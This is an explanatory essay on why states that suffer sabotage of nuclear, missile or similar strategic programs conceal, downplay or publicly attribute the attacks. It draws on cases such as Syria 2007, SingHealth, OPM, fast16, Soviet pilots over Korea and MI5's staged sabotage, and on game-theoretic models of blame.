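# Why sabotaged states conceal or downplay attacks on strategic programs

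## The choices open to a state that has been sabotaged

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a program or facility. It may be physical, such as a bomb in a machine hall, or digital, such as software that makes machines fail. States use it against one another's strategic programs, which are the efforts a government thinks its security or standing depends on. These include nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and, more recently, frontier artificial intelligence. The attacked state (the target) then has to decide what to say about the sabotage.

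A state that complains publicly about an attack can win sympathy, bring in allies and prepare the ground for a response. In September 2021 Germany accused Russian military intelligence of hacking its politicians, and later that month the European Union supported Germany by warning Russia. Governments often ask the public to believe an accusation while keeping the evidence classified, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why do states publicly attribute cyber intrusions* describes joint accusations by several governments as a way to bridge that credibility gap.

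Yet targets often stay quiet, even when they know who attacked them. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) opens with two such cases. Syria did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building, and Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare-earth exports to force the release of a fishing captain. But inaction can harm the victim. Edwards and colleagues assume that this harm is at least as great for a victim that knows its attacker as for one that does not, because the public asks why a powerful state will not respond to a known attacker. They cite the outcry over Washington's slow response after hackers stole and leaked the Democratic National Committee's emails in 2016.

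### Four strategies, and the size of the damage

*Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?* (2021), by the cyber-policy researcher Gil Baram, provides the usual classification of a target's options, which consists of four strategies. Her examples are mostly intrusions into political and civilian networks, but the classification also applies, with little difficulty, to a wrecked laboratory or a burnt-out bomber.

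- Full concealment: the target knows of the attack and says nothing. Syria came close to this in the first days after the Israeli strike of 2007.
- Partial concealment: the target admits the damage but gives another cause. In May 2020 Iran put days of disruption at its Shahid Rajaee port down to a technical malfunction.
- Disclosure without attribution: the target says that someone attacked it and names nobody. Israel did this in April 2020, when it confirmed an attempted breach of its water system's controls and left the press to point at Iran.
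- Public attribution: the target names the attacker, as Germany named Russia.

A government that discloses an attack without attributing it may not know the culprit, or may know and prefer not to say. Singapore's handling of a 2018 theft from SingHealth, its largest health care provider, looks like the second case. The thieves took 1.5 million medical records, including the prime minister's. The head of the national cyber security agency said publicly that this was not the work of "casual hackers or criminal gangs", which leaves few candidates other than a state, but declined to say more, citing operational security. Baram and Sommer (2019), in *Strategic Decision-Making During Cyber Conflict*, use the case to separate the decision to go public from the decision to accuse. Accusing is harder. As Egloff and Smeets (2023) point out in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, it requires understanding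 the operation clearly and weighing several considerations at once.

All four strategies concern the cause of the damage. A target that admits an attack must also decide how much harm to admit. Downplaying means understating that harm, and a target can do it whether or not it names the attacker. A government might publicly accuse a rival while insisting that the raid achieved nothing, or it might report its losses accurately and blame no one. A target can also understate the damage while disguising its cause. When an explosion shook the area of a suspected Iranian missile site in June 2020, a defence ministry spokesman blamed a gas leak in a "public area" and said that there were no casualties and that the fire was under control.

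### How the choice narrows, and how it shifts

A target does not always have all four strategies available. In Baram's account, a state turns to partial concealment only when it can no longer manage full concealment, either because people can see the damage or because the attacker or a third party has disclosed the attack. Yet a state can sometimes hide the cause of visible damage. Sommer and Baram observe in *The Blame Game* that even if a whole country loses its electricity, its government can still call the blackout a technical failure. But when thousands of pagers belonging to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded in September 2024, no one could have passed that off as a manufacturing fault.

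It is harder for a state to conceal an attack that somebody else has disclosed. The security company FireEye publicly described the hacking campaign against German politicians in April 2021, five months before Berlin spoke, so Germany could no longer realistically stay silent. Sometimes the attackers themselves disclose the attack. In June 2022 a hacking group claimed on social media that it had struck Iran's three biggest steel companies, and leaked video showed the damage. Attackers do not usually make such claims. Those who hope to coerce have more reason to take credit than those who want only to disrupt or damage infrastructure. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the latter gain little by announcing an attack and may lose access to the network. Most saboteurs of weapons programs therefore leave it to the target to speak first. Outsiders can also see less of a fenced and guarded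 nuclear or missile site than of a steelworks.

Governments also change their accounts. Iranian officials first blamed a malfunction at the port of Shahid Rajaee but soon admitted that it had suffered a cyberattack. Baram (2022), in *How the cyberwar between Iran and Israel has intensified*, interprets this as part of a wider shift toward openness by both countries. In *Public Secrets*, she measured how common such openness has become among states generally. Moving from silence to disclosure is easier than moving back, because a government can break its silence at any time but can hardly make its public forget an accusation. Its first statement is therefore a poor guide to its settled policy, and may also come from officials who are still finding out what happened.

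### Not knowing, not being sure, and hiding

A sabotaged state that stays silent may not be hiding anything, because it may not know it was attacked. What it knows depends partly on how the attacker designed the operation. Intelligence scholars distinguish covert operations, in which the sponsor conceals its role, from clandestine ones, in which the sponsor tries to conceal the activity itself. The target of a covert operation may see that something has happened; US law describes covert action as activity in which the government's role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Sabotage usually combines the two. A saboteur has to get in unnoticed, as a spy does, but unlike a spy also produces effects. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025) stress in *Sand in the gears* that targets who see those effects often remain unsure of the cause.

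To outsiders, a state that has not detected an attack looks much the same as one that has noticed a problem but cannot explain it, or one that knows about the attack and is concealing it.

The fast16 malware shows how long sabotage can go unnoticed. Its components date from 2005, but the first public analysis, SentinelOne's *fast16*, appeared only in 2026. Researchers traced the malware through an old sample that almost no antivirus engines had detected, and through a list of driver names, leaked in 2017, that operators at the US National Security Agency used to recognise other states' or friendly tools on a machine. Symantec's *Fast16* identifies the programs it tampered with as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, engineering packages that can simulate explosions. The malware acted only on simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre,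 which uranium reaches only under the shock compression of an implosion bomb. One of its three methods then reduced the calculated stresses as density rose, at a rate that would have brought them to one per cent of their true value at twice that density. Because the change was gradual, the curves could still look plausible.

An engineer who distrusted a result would normally rerun the calculation on another computer. Fast16 spread across the local network, so the second computer was likely to return the same wrong answer.

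Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes the malware as probably American and as deployed against Iran. If so, Iran's silence at the time is not evidence of concealment, since there is no sign that anyone there had found the malware. But scientists using the targeted simulation software may have noticed something wrong. Symantec found that the malware had rules for up to ten builds of the software, and one set for an older version seems to come after the set for a newer one. If the attackers added the rules in sequence, the scientists may have seen an anomaly and returned to a version they trusted, and the attackers then added rules for that version too. This would suggest that the scientists suspected a bug. The inference is thin, and Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal.

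Uncertainty about whether a failure was sabotage can by itself serve the attacker's purpose. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models attacks meant to make a state doubt its own competence. Its main case is Stuxnet, the malware that broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while engineers there wondered whether the cause was bad parts, bad engineering or sabotage. Leaders in that position may lose faith in their scientists or start to suspect them of disloyalty. The effect wears off as the target comes to expect such attacks, because it then considers that foreign sabotage may have caused its failures and becomes more optimistic about its own chances of success. A state with experience of sabotage should therefore spend less time unaware that it might be under attack, though it may spend more time suspecting that it is.

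Suspicion can also lead officials to exaggerate an attack or see one where there was none. During the American War of Independence, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval shipyards, and officers became convinced that a large, well-directed gang was responsible. After a train derailment killed 151 people in India in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan, but forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track. Analysts, too, can mistake an accident for a cover-up. Baram cites the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which some experts attributed to a cyberattack, as an example of partial concealment. But the Navy and a team from US Cyber Command found no evidence of a cyberattack, and without one the United States had nothing to conceal.

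A later admission helps tell the three conditions apart, but mainly if it establishes when officials knew. Iran's change of story about the port is equally consistent with the government lying for a few days and with it taking a few days to find the intrusion. Internal documents dated before the public statement would be better evidence. Outsiders seldom obtain them, although Israel stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear plans in 2018.

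Personnel decisions are a rougher guide to what a government believes. One that dismisses engineers for incompetence probably thinks it has an engineering problem, while arrests for espionage suggest that it suspects sabotage, though the people arrested may be innocent. Replacing a broken part with an identical one suggests that managers believe it simply malfunctioned, but if they also change suppliers, rebuild the network and rewrite access rules, they probably suspect something else. A state that makes no such changes may still know about the sabotage, because it may have found an intruder and left him in place to watch him.

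Some evidence casts doubt on an official account without establishing sabotage. Iran said the June 2020 fire was in a public area, but Baram, Ram and Ben Israel (2021) note in *Cyberwar Between Iran and Israel Out in the Open* that army personnel, not firefighters, put it out. This is a reason to doubt Iran's account of the location, but it does not show whether gas or sabotage caused the explosion.

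The best-hidden attacks never enter the record, so any collection of known cases leans toward attacks that somebody failed to hide. Paikowsky and Baram, in *Confess or Deny?*, found so few admitted attacks to study that they proposed using hypothetical scenarios instead.

### Who hears the statement

A government's public statement about sabotage reaches several audiences at once. The attacker will look for clues to what the operation achieved and whether the government knows how the attacker got in. The public at home may become frightened or demand retaliation. The program's staff will want to know whether the government blames them, and whether they can trust their equipment and each other. Allies may offer help, or may wonder whether the secrets they have shared are safe. If the program is subject to international inspection, inspectors will ask what was at the damaged site and what happened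 to the material there. Other rivals will learn that someone got in, and may try the same method.

A state that says nothing in public can still confidentially brief an ally or warn the attacker. However, private messages can leak, and staff who know what happened will notice if the official account differs.

The possible motives for concealment mostly relate to one of these audiences. Leaders may want to save face at home or abroad. They may fear that an open accusation will create pressure to retaliate and so lead to escalation. Counterintelligence officers may ask for silence so that they can study the attacker's methods, feed him false information or protect the sources that identified him. A target may want to keep the attacker from learning how much damage he did, or other enemies from learning where it is weak. It may also hope to prevent public alarm and deny the attacker glory. Trade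 can matter too. Baram suggests that Singapore named no one in the SingHealth case partly to protect its economic relationship with China. A state that conducts secret attacks of its own may value general vagueness about such attacks. Baram and colleagues see this benefit in Iran's partial and shifting accounts.

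## Theories of saving face and avoiding escalation

A government that announces an attack must then respond to it or explain why it is doing nothing. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson bases a theory of secrecy on that pressure. He studies covert military interventions, in which a major power secretly sends forces into someone else's war, and tries to explain why rival powers often help to keep these interventions secret even though they almost always detect them. Much of his reasoning also applies to a state that discovers sabotage in one of its strategic programs.

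Suppose two rivals both want to keep a conflict small. One secretly attacks the other, which finds out. If the news reaches the victim's public, hawkish politicians, officers and newspapers will call for retaliation, and a leader who prefers restraint will suffer politically. If the leader gives in and strikes back, the attacker's government faces the same demands from its own hawks. Each reprisal may be modest, but a series of them can end in a war that neither government wanted. If the victim says nothing, the calls for retaliation never start. The attacker doesn't want reprisals either, so it also keeps quiet. Carson calls this collusion, although Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret*, notes that he mostly means tacit cooperation rather than an actual agreement.

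The two dangers in the theory are hawks at home and rivals misreading each other. Governments tend to assume the worst about an adversary, and an open attack can look like the start of a larger campaign. An attacker that hides its role shows that it cares enough to act but wants to avoid an open provocation. A victim that detects the attack and does not expose it shows similar restraint. Secrecy can therefore be useful even when the rival government sees through it.

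Carson took part of this idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre. People keep up appearances in front of an audience and do things backstage that would spoil the performance. Carson's earlier article on Korea, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), describes a "backstage" in which adversaries can exceed the agreed limits of a war without creating pressure to escalate. The audience is the public, for whom both governments keep up the appearance of a limited war.

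### Soviet pilots over Korea

In August 1950 the Soviet Union secretly moved MiG-15 fighters to Antung, on the Chinese side of the North Korean border, and in early November Soviet pilots began flying combat missions over North Korea. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley*, the aircraft carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and the pilots had orders to speak only Korean phrases over the radio, but during combat they spoke Russian and American pilots heard them. In American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby explains that the pilots also wore Chinese uniforms and had to stay away from territory held by UN forces, where a pilot who was shot down would have revealed the secret.

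American intelligence took some months to confirm that Russian pilots were flying in the Korean War. A top-secret daily report, *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951), passed on an Air Force finding of 29 March that fighter pilots and ground radar stations were talking to each other in excellent Russian. It called this the first acceptable evidence of Russian involvement, which analysts had suspected for some time. Doubt may therefore partly explain American silence during the first winter. It cannot explain the later silence, because intelligence agency memos from late 1951 and early 1952, quoted by Winter-Levy, described a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union, with as many as 30,000 Russians involved and more than 150 of their aircraft in daily combat.

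On 18 November 1952, Soviet MiGs fought US Navy jets over the Sea of Japan. Four pilots died, and both governments denied that the fight had happened (Liebman 2022, *Panther vs. MiG*). Weathersby says that Truman kept it secret to prevent a domestic outcry for war against the Soviet Union.

The United States acknowledged the air war but went along with the fiction that the enemy pilots were Chinese, which let the public blame the wrong attacker. This response is not one of Baram's four strategies. A sabotaged state can do the same only if it has a plausible substitute to blame, such as a criminal gang or a domestic opposition group.

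Korea is good evidence for Carson's theory because weakness is a poor explanation for the American silence. It was Stalin who feared American strategic airpower. According to *The Russians in MiG Alley* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wanted to avoid giving the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack, and he pulled Soviet advisers out of North Korean divisions to avoid their capture. The article suggests that Stalin probably expected his aircrews' presence to stay secret. If so, the false markings were only a disguise, and Carson's idea that covert action signals restraint fits the Soviet side less well. His account of the American side does not depend on what Stalin expected.

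### Objections to the theory

*Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020) contains three reviews of the book and Carson's reply. One reviewer, John Schuessler, reports that the theory correctly accounts for both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied. The 16 come from the wars in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, none of which grew into a general war between the great powers. The cases can show that leaders feared escalation and acted on that fear, but not how often exposure would have led to escalation.

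Schuessler also finds a tension in the theory. It requires large-scale war to be so bad that every major power wants to avoid it, yet so hard to avoid that they must use secrecy to prevent it. Schuessler asks why hawks have so much influence if everyone can see that escalation would be a disaster. Carson answers that the danger is inadvertent escalation, in which each side retaliates without intending the eventual outcome.

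Schuessler's own explanation is that the great powers could fight these wars in secret because the stakes were moderate and they could tolerate losing. He would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. The stakes in a strategic program are high by definition, but a single act of sabotage rarely ends it. A state that has lost some months of enrichment still has its program, which it could lose altogether in an open war. By Schuessler's logic, states should stay silent more often when they can repair the damage than when an attack threatens to end the program for good.

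Jessica Weeks, the second reviewer, doubts that silence is politically safe. Carson's theory assumes that the public wants a firm response, so a leader who conceals the response appears to be doing nothing about a threat, and opponents will say so. If the secret leaks, voters may also punish the leader for deceiving them. Weeks thinks these risks weigh more on democratic leaders than on autocrats, whose key supporters know what is going on. Carson concedes that he said little about the appearance of inaction. He suggests that a president can reassure hawkish legislators in closed briefings, and he doubts that many leaders could survive politically after taking their country into a large war.

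In Weeks's example, the public can already see the threat. When saboteurs damage a closed facility, however, the public may not know about it, so a leader who stays silent does not look passive. If the attack becomes known, the leader has to answer for both the inaction and the cover-up.

Her other objection is that leaders partly choose how much risk of escalation they run. If autocrats take more risks and also find secrets easier to keep, the type of government might explain both the danger and the secrecy. Carson replies that escalation also depends on opponents and third parties, and that governments as different as Hitler's, Brezhnev's and Truman's all intervened covertly. The type of government is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it may still affect how long a secret lasts. The third reviewer, Dan Reiter, cites research suggesting that authoritarian states are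 better at hiding terrorist attacks on their own soil.

Reiter asks the more basic question of why a public denial should matter when everyone knows the truth. He thinks Carson's answer, escalation control, is only one instance of a wider human habit of agreeing to ignore what everyone can see. Winter-Levy worries that governments will have to rely more on refusing to acknowledge what people already know, because satellite images, smartphones and private investigators expose more covert activity than they used to. That makes Reiter's question more pressing, and part of the answer lies in what "face" means.

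### Two meanings of face

People who say that a state hid an attack to save face may mean that it was protecting its reputation for resolve, which is other states' expectation that it will fight back. Thomas Schelling, the American theorist of nuclear strategy, called a reputation for action "one of the few things worth fighting over". In *Honor, Symbols, and War*, Barry O'Neill uses game theory to analyze honor, face, prestige and insults, treating such symbolic matters as part of strategy.

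Saving face may also mean avoiding the feeling of humiliation. Friedrichs, in an article on recognition in world politics, treats honor, face and dignity as different ways people establish their self-worth, including through the groups they belong to. In-Mind's *The Role of Honor and Culture in Group-Based Humiliation, Anger and Shame* gives the example of watching a neighbouring country's football fans burn one's national flag. The viewer loses nothing material and may never meet those fans, but is likely to feel angry, ashamed and humiliated. Wrecked centrifuges can have a similar effect in a country that takes national pride in its nuclear program.

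Protecting a reputation for resolve and avoiding humiliation involve different audiences. A reputation for resolve depends on what possible challengers believe, and the attacker is one of them. The attacker already knows what it did, but hiding the attack from the public can leave it unsure whether the target has noticed the attack or identified who was behind it. A target that does not know about an attack has not backed down from one, so the attacker can infer little about its resolve from its inaction. Humiliation depends more on the target's own leaders, officers and citizens, so a leader who expected no further attacks would still have reason to spare them the embarrassment.

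Humiliation can also contribute to the escalation Carson describes, because people who feel humiliated often want revenge. A leader may hide an attack out of wounded pride, but even one who feels no shame may hide it for fear that a humiliated public would want revenge.

Both meanings help explain why an unacknowledged attack puts less pressure on the victim to respond. When an attacker boasts of a strike or the victim denounces one, other states and the victim's own citizens learn of it together, and each knows that the others know. They watch for the victim's response, and if it does nothing, they conclude that it backed down. When neither side acknowledges the strike, outsiders may have strong suspicions, but they cannot be sure that the victim knows who did it, or even that it was an attack. They therefore have less reason to treat inaction as surrender. The victim can wait, choose a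 smaller response or do nothing without having to defend that choice in public. Replying to the roundtable, Carson pointed to recent episodes between Iran and the United States in which covert responses seemed to show a wish to de-escalate, while open ones seemed to invite a wider conflict.

### The blame game

Carson's theory explains why a government might want silence but gives no rule for when silence is the better choice. Edwards and colleagues provide one in the form of a game. An attacker, A, decides whether to attack a victim, B. If A attacks, A gains G and B loses L. B then decides whether to blame A.

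A is either vulnerable to blame or not. If A is vulnerable, it loses l and B gains g when B blames it. A could be vulnerable because B can hit back, or because exposure would embarrass A in front of states whose goodwill it needs. If A is not vulnerable, blame doesn't harm A but does harm B. Edwards and colleagues suggest that B could lose reputation by issuing an ultimatum and not following through, embarrass itself by revealing its powerlessness, or suffer retaliation from A.

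B also comes in two types. A knowledgeable B can tell whether blame would hurt A, while an unsure B cannot, either because it has no convincing evidence against A or because it cannot judge A's position. Both types know that someone has attacked them, so the game leaves out victims that have not noticed an attack. An unsure victim loses n if it does not blame A, and a knowledgeable one loses N. N is at least as large as n, since knowing the culprit makes inaction look worse. A knowledgeable victim loses c if it blames an attacker that it cannot hurt, and an unsure victim loses C. C is at least as large as c, because accusing someone on weak evidence does more harm to a government's reputation.

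The table gives B's payoffs after an attack, leaving out the loss L, which is the same in every case.

| What the victim does | Attacker is vulnerable | Attacker is not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure victim blames | g | −C |
| Unsure victim does not blame | −n | −n |
| Knowledgeable victim blames | g | −c |
| Knowledgeable victim does not blame | −N | −N |

Given the payoffs in the table, a knowledgeable victim (B) always blames a vulnerable attacker, since it gains g by doing so and would lose N otherwise. It blames an attacker it cannot hurt only if N is greater than c, that is, if it would lose more by doing nothing than by making a futile accusation.

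An unsure victim has to rely on a probability. Let v be its belief that A is vulnerable. If it blames, it expects vg − (1 − v)C, and if it does not, it gets −n. Blaming is better when v is greater than

v* = (C − n)/(g + C).

(The conclusion of the paper prints a different formula, which includes the attacker's gain G and does not follow from these payoffs.)

If C = 10, g = 6 and the victim loses 2 by doing nothing, the threshold is (10 − 2)/16, or 0.5, so the victim should accuse A if it thinks A is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If the victim loses nothing by doing nothing, the threshold rises to 0.625. If inaction provokes strong protest and the victim loses 8, the threshold falls to 0.125, and the victim should accuse A even if it thinks there is only a one-in-seven chance that A is vulnerable.

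A's choice depends on what it expects from B. An attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks, because blame cannot hurt it. Suppose A is vulnerable and knows that B's belief v is above the threshold. B will then blame A whether or not B is knowledgeable, so A should attack only if G is greater than l. If v is below the threshold, B will blame A only if B is knowledgeable. If the probability of that is k, A expects G − kl from attacking and should attack when k is less than G/l.

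The game therefore has three possible outcomes: no attack, an attack that B blames on A, and an attack that B tolerates. Edwards and colleagues treat Syria's silence toward Israel in 2007 as tolerance, and the American response to the hacking of the Democratic National Committee as blame. President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect on Russia, but as pressure at home grew, doing nothing became worse for him than making an accusation that might not hurt Russia. Robert Axelrod, who helped develop the game, says in the University of Michigan's *Axelrod on "the blame game" for measuring cyber attack response* (2017) that assigning blame is also risky, because people then expect their government to act and there may be nothing it can do.

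### Blaming and hiding are different choices

The blame game shows when a victim should not make an accusation, but it does not include the option of hiding the attack. The game makes no distinction between a government that says "someone attacked us and we are investigating" and one that blames a gas leak, because neither blames A.

Concealment affects the game through n and N. People do not demand a response to an attack they have never heard of, so hiding one lowers the cost of inaction and makes restraint more attractive. Edwards and colleagues advise a victim facing an invulnerable attacker to reduce the public outcry if it can. With the numbers above, if hiding an attack cut the cost of inaction from 8 to 2, the government's threshold for blame would rise from 0.125 to 0.5. In the game, then, the secrecy Carson describes is a way to keep N small.

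A state that knows who attacked it can also benefit from pretending to be unsure. Suppose a futile accusation would do it 5 units of harm, and public anger at ignoring a known attacker would do it 8. It is then better off making the accusation. But if it can persuade the public that it does not know who was responsible, and this reduces the harm from inaction to 2, it is better off accusing no one. This may be one reason why governments announce attacks without naming anyone.

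A fuller model would also include the risks of concealment. If the secret comes out, the government may face the outcry it was trying to avoid, plus anger at the lie. A government therefore gains less from hiding an attack when exposure is more likely or when people would be angrier about being deceived.

The theory also assumes that leaders dislike the outcry, which is not always true. Schuessler, whose research covers Franklin Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and George W. Bush, has studied leaders who wanted to fight and had to persuade a reluctant public. Such a leader has good reason to publicise an attack, and perhaps to exaggerate it. The blame game cannot represent this, because in it a victim never gains from blaming an attacker it cannot hurt. Schuessler suggests that the public may be more dovish than its leaders would like in peacetime and more hawkish than they would like once a war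 is under way. Much sabotage of nuclear and missile programs takes place in peacetime, though an attack on home soil may change public opinion quickly. Survey experiments can test how strongly people react, and whether a denial calms them, more directly than theory can.

### Whether silence invites further attacks

One argument against silence is that an attacker who gets away with sabotage will try it again. Many Cold War strategists similarly argued that a state that gives in once looks weak and will face more challenges, both from the same rival and from others watching. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces how later scholars disputed and then partly restored this argument. Jonathan Mercer held that people attribute an ally's firmness to circumstances, so a state cannot earn a reputation for resolve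 by fighting for one. Daryl Press argued that governments judge a threat by the current balance of power and the interests at stake, regardless of what the other side did last time. But Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, using a large dataset of military disputes, found that states that had stood firm in past crises faced fewer challenges in the following years. Experiments by Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter also supported the argument, as players in a repeated game gradually built reputations for resolve.

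The statistical evidence supports the argument that silence is dangerous, but most of it comes from public disputes. If only the two governments know about an attack, other rivals cannot conclude that the victim is soft. The attacker can still conclude this, unless it thinks the victim never noticed. Concealment should therefore protect a state's reputation more with third parties than with the attacker.

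In the blame game, concealment can invite attack in another way. Suppose that C = 10 and g = 6 as before, and that an unsure victim believes there is a 0.55 chance that A is vulnerable. If inaction lowers the victim's payoff by 2, the threshold for blaming is 0.5, so it will blame A. A vulnerable attacker that would gain 3 from the attack and lose 12 from blame will therefore not attack. Now suppose the victim becomes so good at hiding attacks that inaction no longer lowers its payoff. The threshold rises to 0.625 and the victim no longer blames. If the attacker understands this and thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the victim is knowledgeable, it expects 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 from attacking, and it attacks. Hiding attacks removes the public pressure that would have led the victim to blame, and with it the threat that deterred the attacker. The victim would lose nothing this way against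 an attacker that blame cannot hurt, because that attacker strikes whatever the victim does.

A state that stays silent about sabotage can still punish the attacker in private. *Covert Communication*, which examines American and Soviet covert aid in Angola and Afghanistan, found that adversaries noticed each other's secret programs and drew conclusions about resolve from them. The programs were credible signals because they cost money that could not be recovered, risked a counter-move and exposed leaders to political trouble at home. A sabotaged state could likewise send a private warning or carry out an unacknowledged reprisal, which would show the attacker that sabotage has consequences without informing the public. This option is open only to states that can strike back secretly, and the attacker has to understand who is responding and to what.

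### Telling face-saving from weakness

A target that stays silent to avoid losing face can look just like one that stays silent because it cannot hurt the attacker. The blame game does not distinguish between these reasons, since c includes both the embarrassment of an empty threat and the damage from the attacker's retaliation.

The most useful evidence for distinguishing face-saving from weakness is how the target responds when somebody else reveals the attack. Exposure adds an audience but doesn't change the target's own ability to retaliate. A target that was silent only because it was weak should remain passive, though it may complain more loudly. If it was avoiding public pressure or humiliation, it should now be more willing to retaliate, even with consequences it would not accept while the attack was secret. The comparison works only if the target already knew who had attacked it,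 because learning the attacker's identity could itself change the response. It also helps if the disclosure brings no new offers of support from allies.

A state's secret behaviour before an attack is exposed also offers evidence of why it is hiding the attack. A state that quietly retaliates while publicly denying the attack evidently has some means of doing harm. If it also tells the attacker privately that it knows what happened, it is probably worried about its reputation for resolve, since the message does nothing to spare its own people's feelings. If it hides the attack even from friendly governments that could help it repair the damage or catch the intruder, avoiding humiliation becomes a more likely motive, although fear of leaks would lead to the same behaviour. A target that neither retaliates nor warns anyone may be weak, or may have decided that the damage was not worth a fight.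 Only records of its leaders' discussions at the time are likely to show which.

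## Hiding an attack to protect an investigation

A government that announces an act of sabotage may reveal to the saboteur that it has found his work, how it identified him and how much damage he did. A target may therefore keep quiet even if it fears neither escalation nor embarrassment. Baram notes that silence lets the target study and deceive the saboteur, and Rovner and colleagues add that a victim who accuses nobody can rebuild its defences without alerting him. The harm publicity would do changes as the investigation moves from the first sign of trouble to containment, arrests, repair and an announcement.

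### Detection and containment

The SingHealth theft of 2018 shows how little officials may know at the start. According to the Ministry of Health's *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System* (2018), administrators noticed unusual activity on a database on 4 July and blocked the connections. They did not confirm that it was an attack until 10 July, because the hospitals' systems handle millions of queries a day, most unusual ones turn out to be legitimate, and the thief had been removing his traces. An announcement in those six days might have been a false alarm. It could also have prompted the thief to erase any remaining evidence.

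The thief could tell that someone had noticed him because his connections had stopped working. Containment usually alerts the attacker whether or not the public is told, so a government that wants to keep watching him must leave him some access.

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held background files on people with security clearances, took that risk in 2014. It learned in March that hackers were taking data from its network, and SecurityWeek reports that it then monitored the intruder. Krebs on Security (2016), drawing on a House committee's investigation, reports that OPM stopped waiting because the hacker had loaded keystroke-logging software onto several database administrators' workstations and was getting close to the clearance files. On 27 May OPM tried to expel him in a single operation it called the "Big Bang".

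Defenders who watch an intruder hope to find all his routes in, so that they can close them together. OPM watched one hacker for about two months but missed a second, who had logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed a back door. The second hacker still had access after OPM expelled the first. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, argued that OPM could have prevented the later thefts by securing its data in March 2014, according to Dark Reading's *OPM breach two waves of attacks likely connected congressional probe concludes*. The committee also criticised OPM for not disclosing the 2014 breach.

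Watching a saboteur is riskier than watching a spy, because the saboteur may wreck machines while the spy may only steal more files. In a nuclear or missile program, watching therefore makes sense mainly when the defenders can first make the attack harmless.

### Arrests, and sabotage that never happened

*The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes how MI5, Britain's domestic security service, turned captured German agents into double agents who went on reporting to Germany under British control. Masterman, an Oxford historian who helped run the system, wrote the book in 1945 as a secret official report. Its foreword explains why counterintelligence officers are slow to make arrests. An arrest removes one agent but prompts his employers to send another, who may go unrecognised. It is often better to watch the known agent, and better still to recruit him.

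One such agent was Eddie Chapman, a professional safe-breaker. German military intelligence trained him as a saboteur and parachuted him into Cambridgeshire in December 1942 to attack the de Havilland factory that made the Mosquito bomber. MI5's *Eddie Chapman* recounts that he gave himself up at once, and that MI5 was expecting him because the British had broken the German codes. Publicity would have ended his usefulness and might have led the Germans to ask how much the British had known.

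MI5 instead staged the sabotage. On the night of 29 January 1943, camouflage experts scattered rubble around the factory's power plant, built replicas of wrecked transformers out of wood and papier-mâché, and painted sheets to look like half-demolished walls from the air. The *Daily Express* ran a planted story about an explosion at a factory outside London. Chapman radioed his German controllers that he had succeeded, and MI5 sent him back to them. They gave him the Iron Cross.

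Masterman describes other faked attacks, including a fire at a food store in Wealdstone in 1941 and an explosion at a generating station in Bury St Edmunds in 1943. After the explosion, a German broadcast claimed that more than 150 workmen had died. The fakes preserved the agents' standing with Germany and helped MI5 obtain samples of German sabotage equipment. In the Bury St Edmunds case, most of this equipment was captured British material.

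In these cases, the press reported damage that had not occurred, while the British government hid its control of the saboteurs. This was the opposite of blaming a real attack on a gas leak. A public report of successful sabotage can therefore be as misleading as a denial.

Masterman had a stake in the story, since he hoped that publishing it would help restore confidence in the secret services. But German records support parts of it. For example, a captured Air Ministry file from 1941 shows that officials accepted forged British documents as genuine. The British were also reading German messages, so they could check whether the enemy believed them, which few sabotaged states can do. A state without such access may keep protecting a secret that the attacker has already guessed.

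The deception also could not last indefinitely. Masterman and his colleagues feared that if the Germans saw through one important agent, they would re-examine all the others. He doubted that the system could have survived if the Normandy landings had been postponed to the end of 1944.

### Repair

Announcing an attack before repairs are complete can show other attackers where to get in. In the SingHealth case, officials detected further malicious activity after their first countermeasures, and on 19 July they blocked SingHealth staff from browsing the internet. They told the public the next day, when they judged the situation stable, although investigations were continuing. Members of parliament asked why the announcement had taken more than two weeks.

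The public version of the inquiry's report, issued in January 2019, left out the network's design and the technical weaknesses that the thief exploited. A government has good reason to withhold such details while the weaknesses remain unrepaired, but it rarely needs to hide the whole attack.

Quiet repairs can also mislead the attacker. Libicki (2012), in *The Specter of Non-Obvious Warfare*, examines attacks in which the victim cannot be sure who struck, or even whether anyone did. He suggests that a state may use such an attack to test a technique and probe the target's defences, but that the test works against the attacker if the target learns where it is vulnerable. A target that fixes the weakness without saying so sets the attacker back further, because the attacker may build its next operation around a flaw that no longer exists.

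### Naming the attacker without exposing the source

A government that names its attacker can expect to be asked how it knows. It may have intercepted a message, gained access to the attacker's computers or heard from an informant. Even if the government presents no evidence, the attacker has reason to look for a leak and may find it quickly if only a few people knew about the operation.

In the Farewell case, American officials had only suspected the scale of Soviet technology theft until 1981, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence 4,000 documents about it, as Weiss (1996) recounts in *Duping the Soviets*. A detailed public accusation based on those documents would have put Vetrov in danger.

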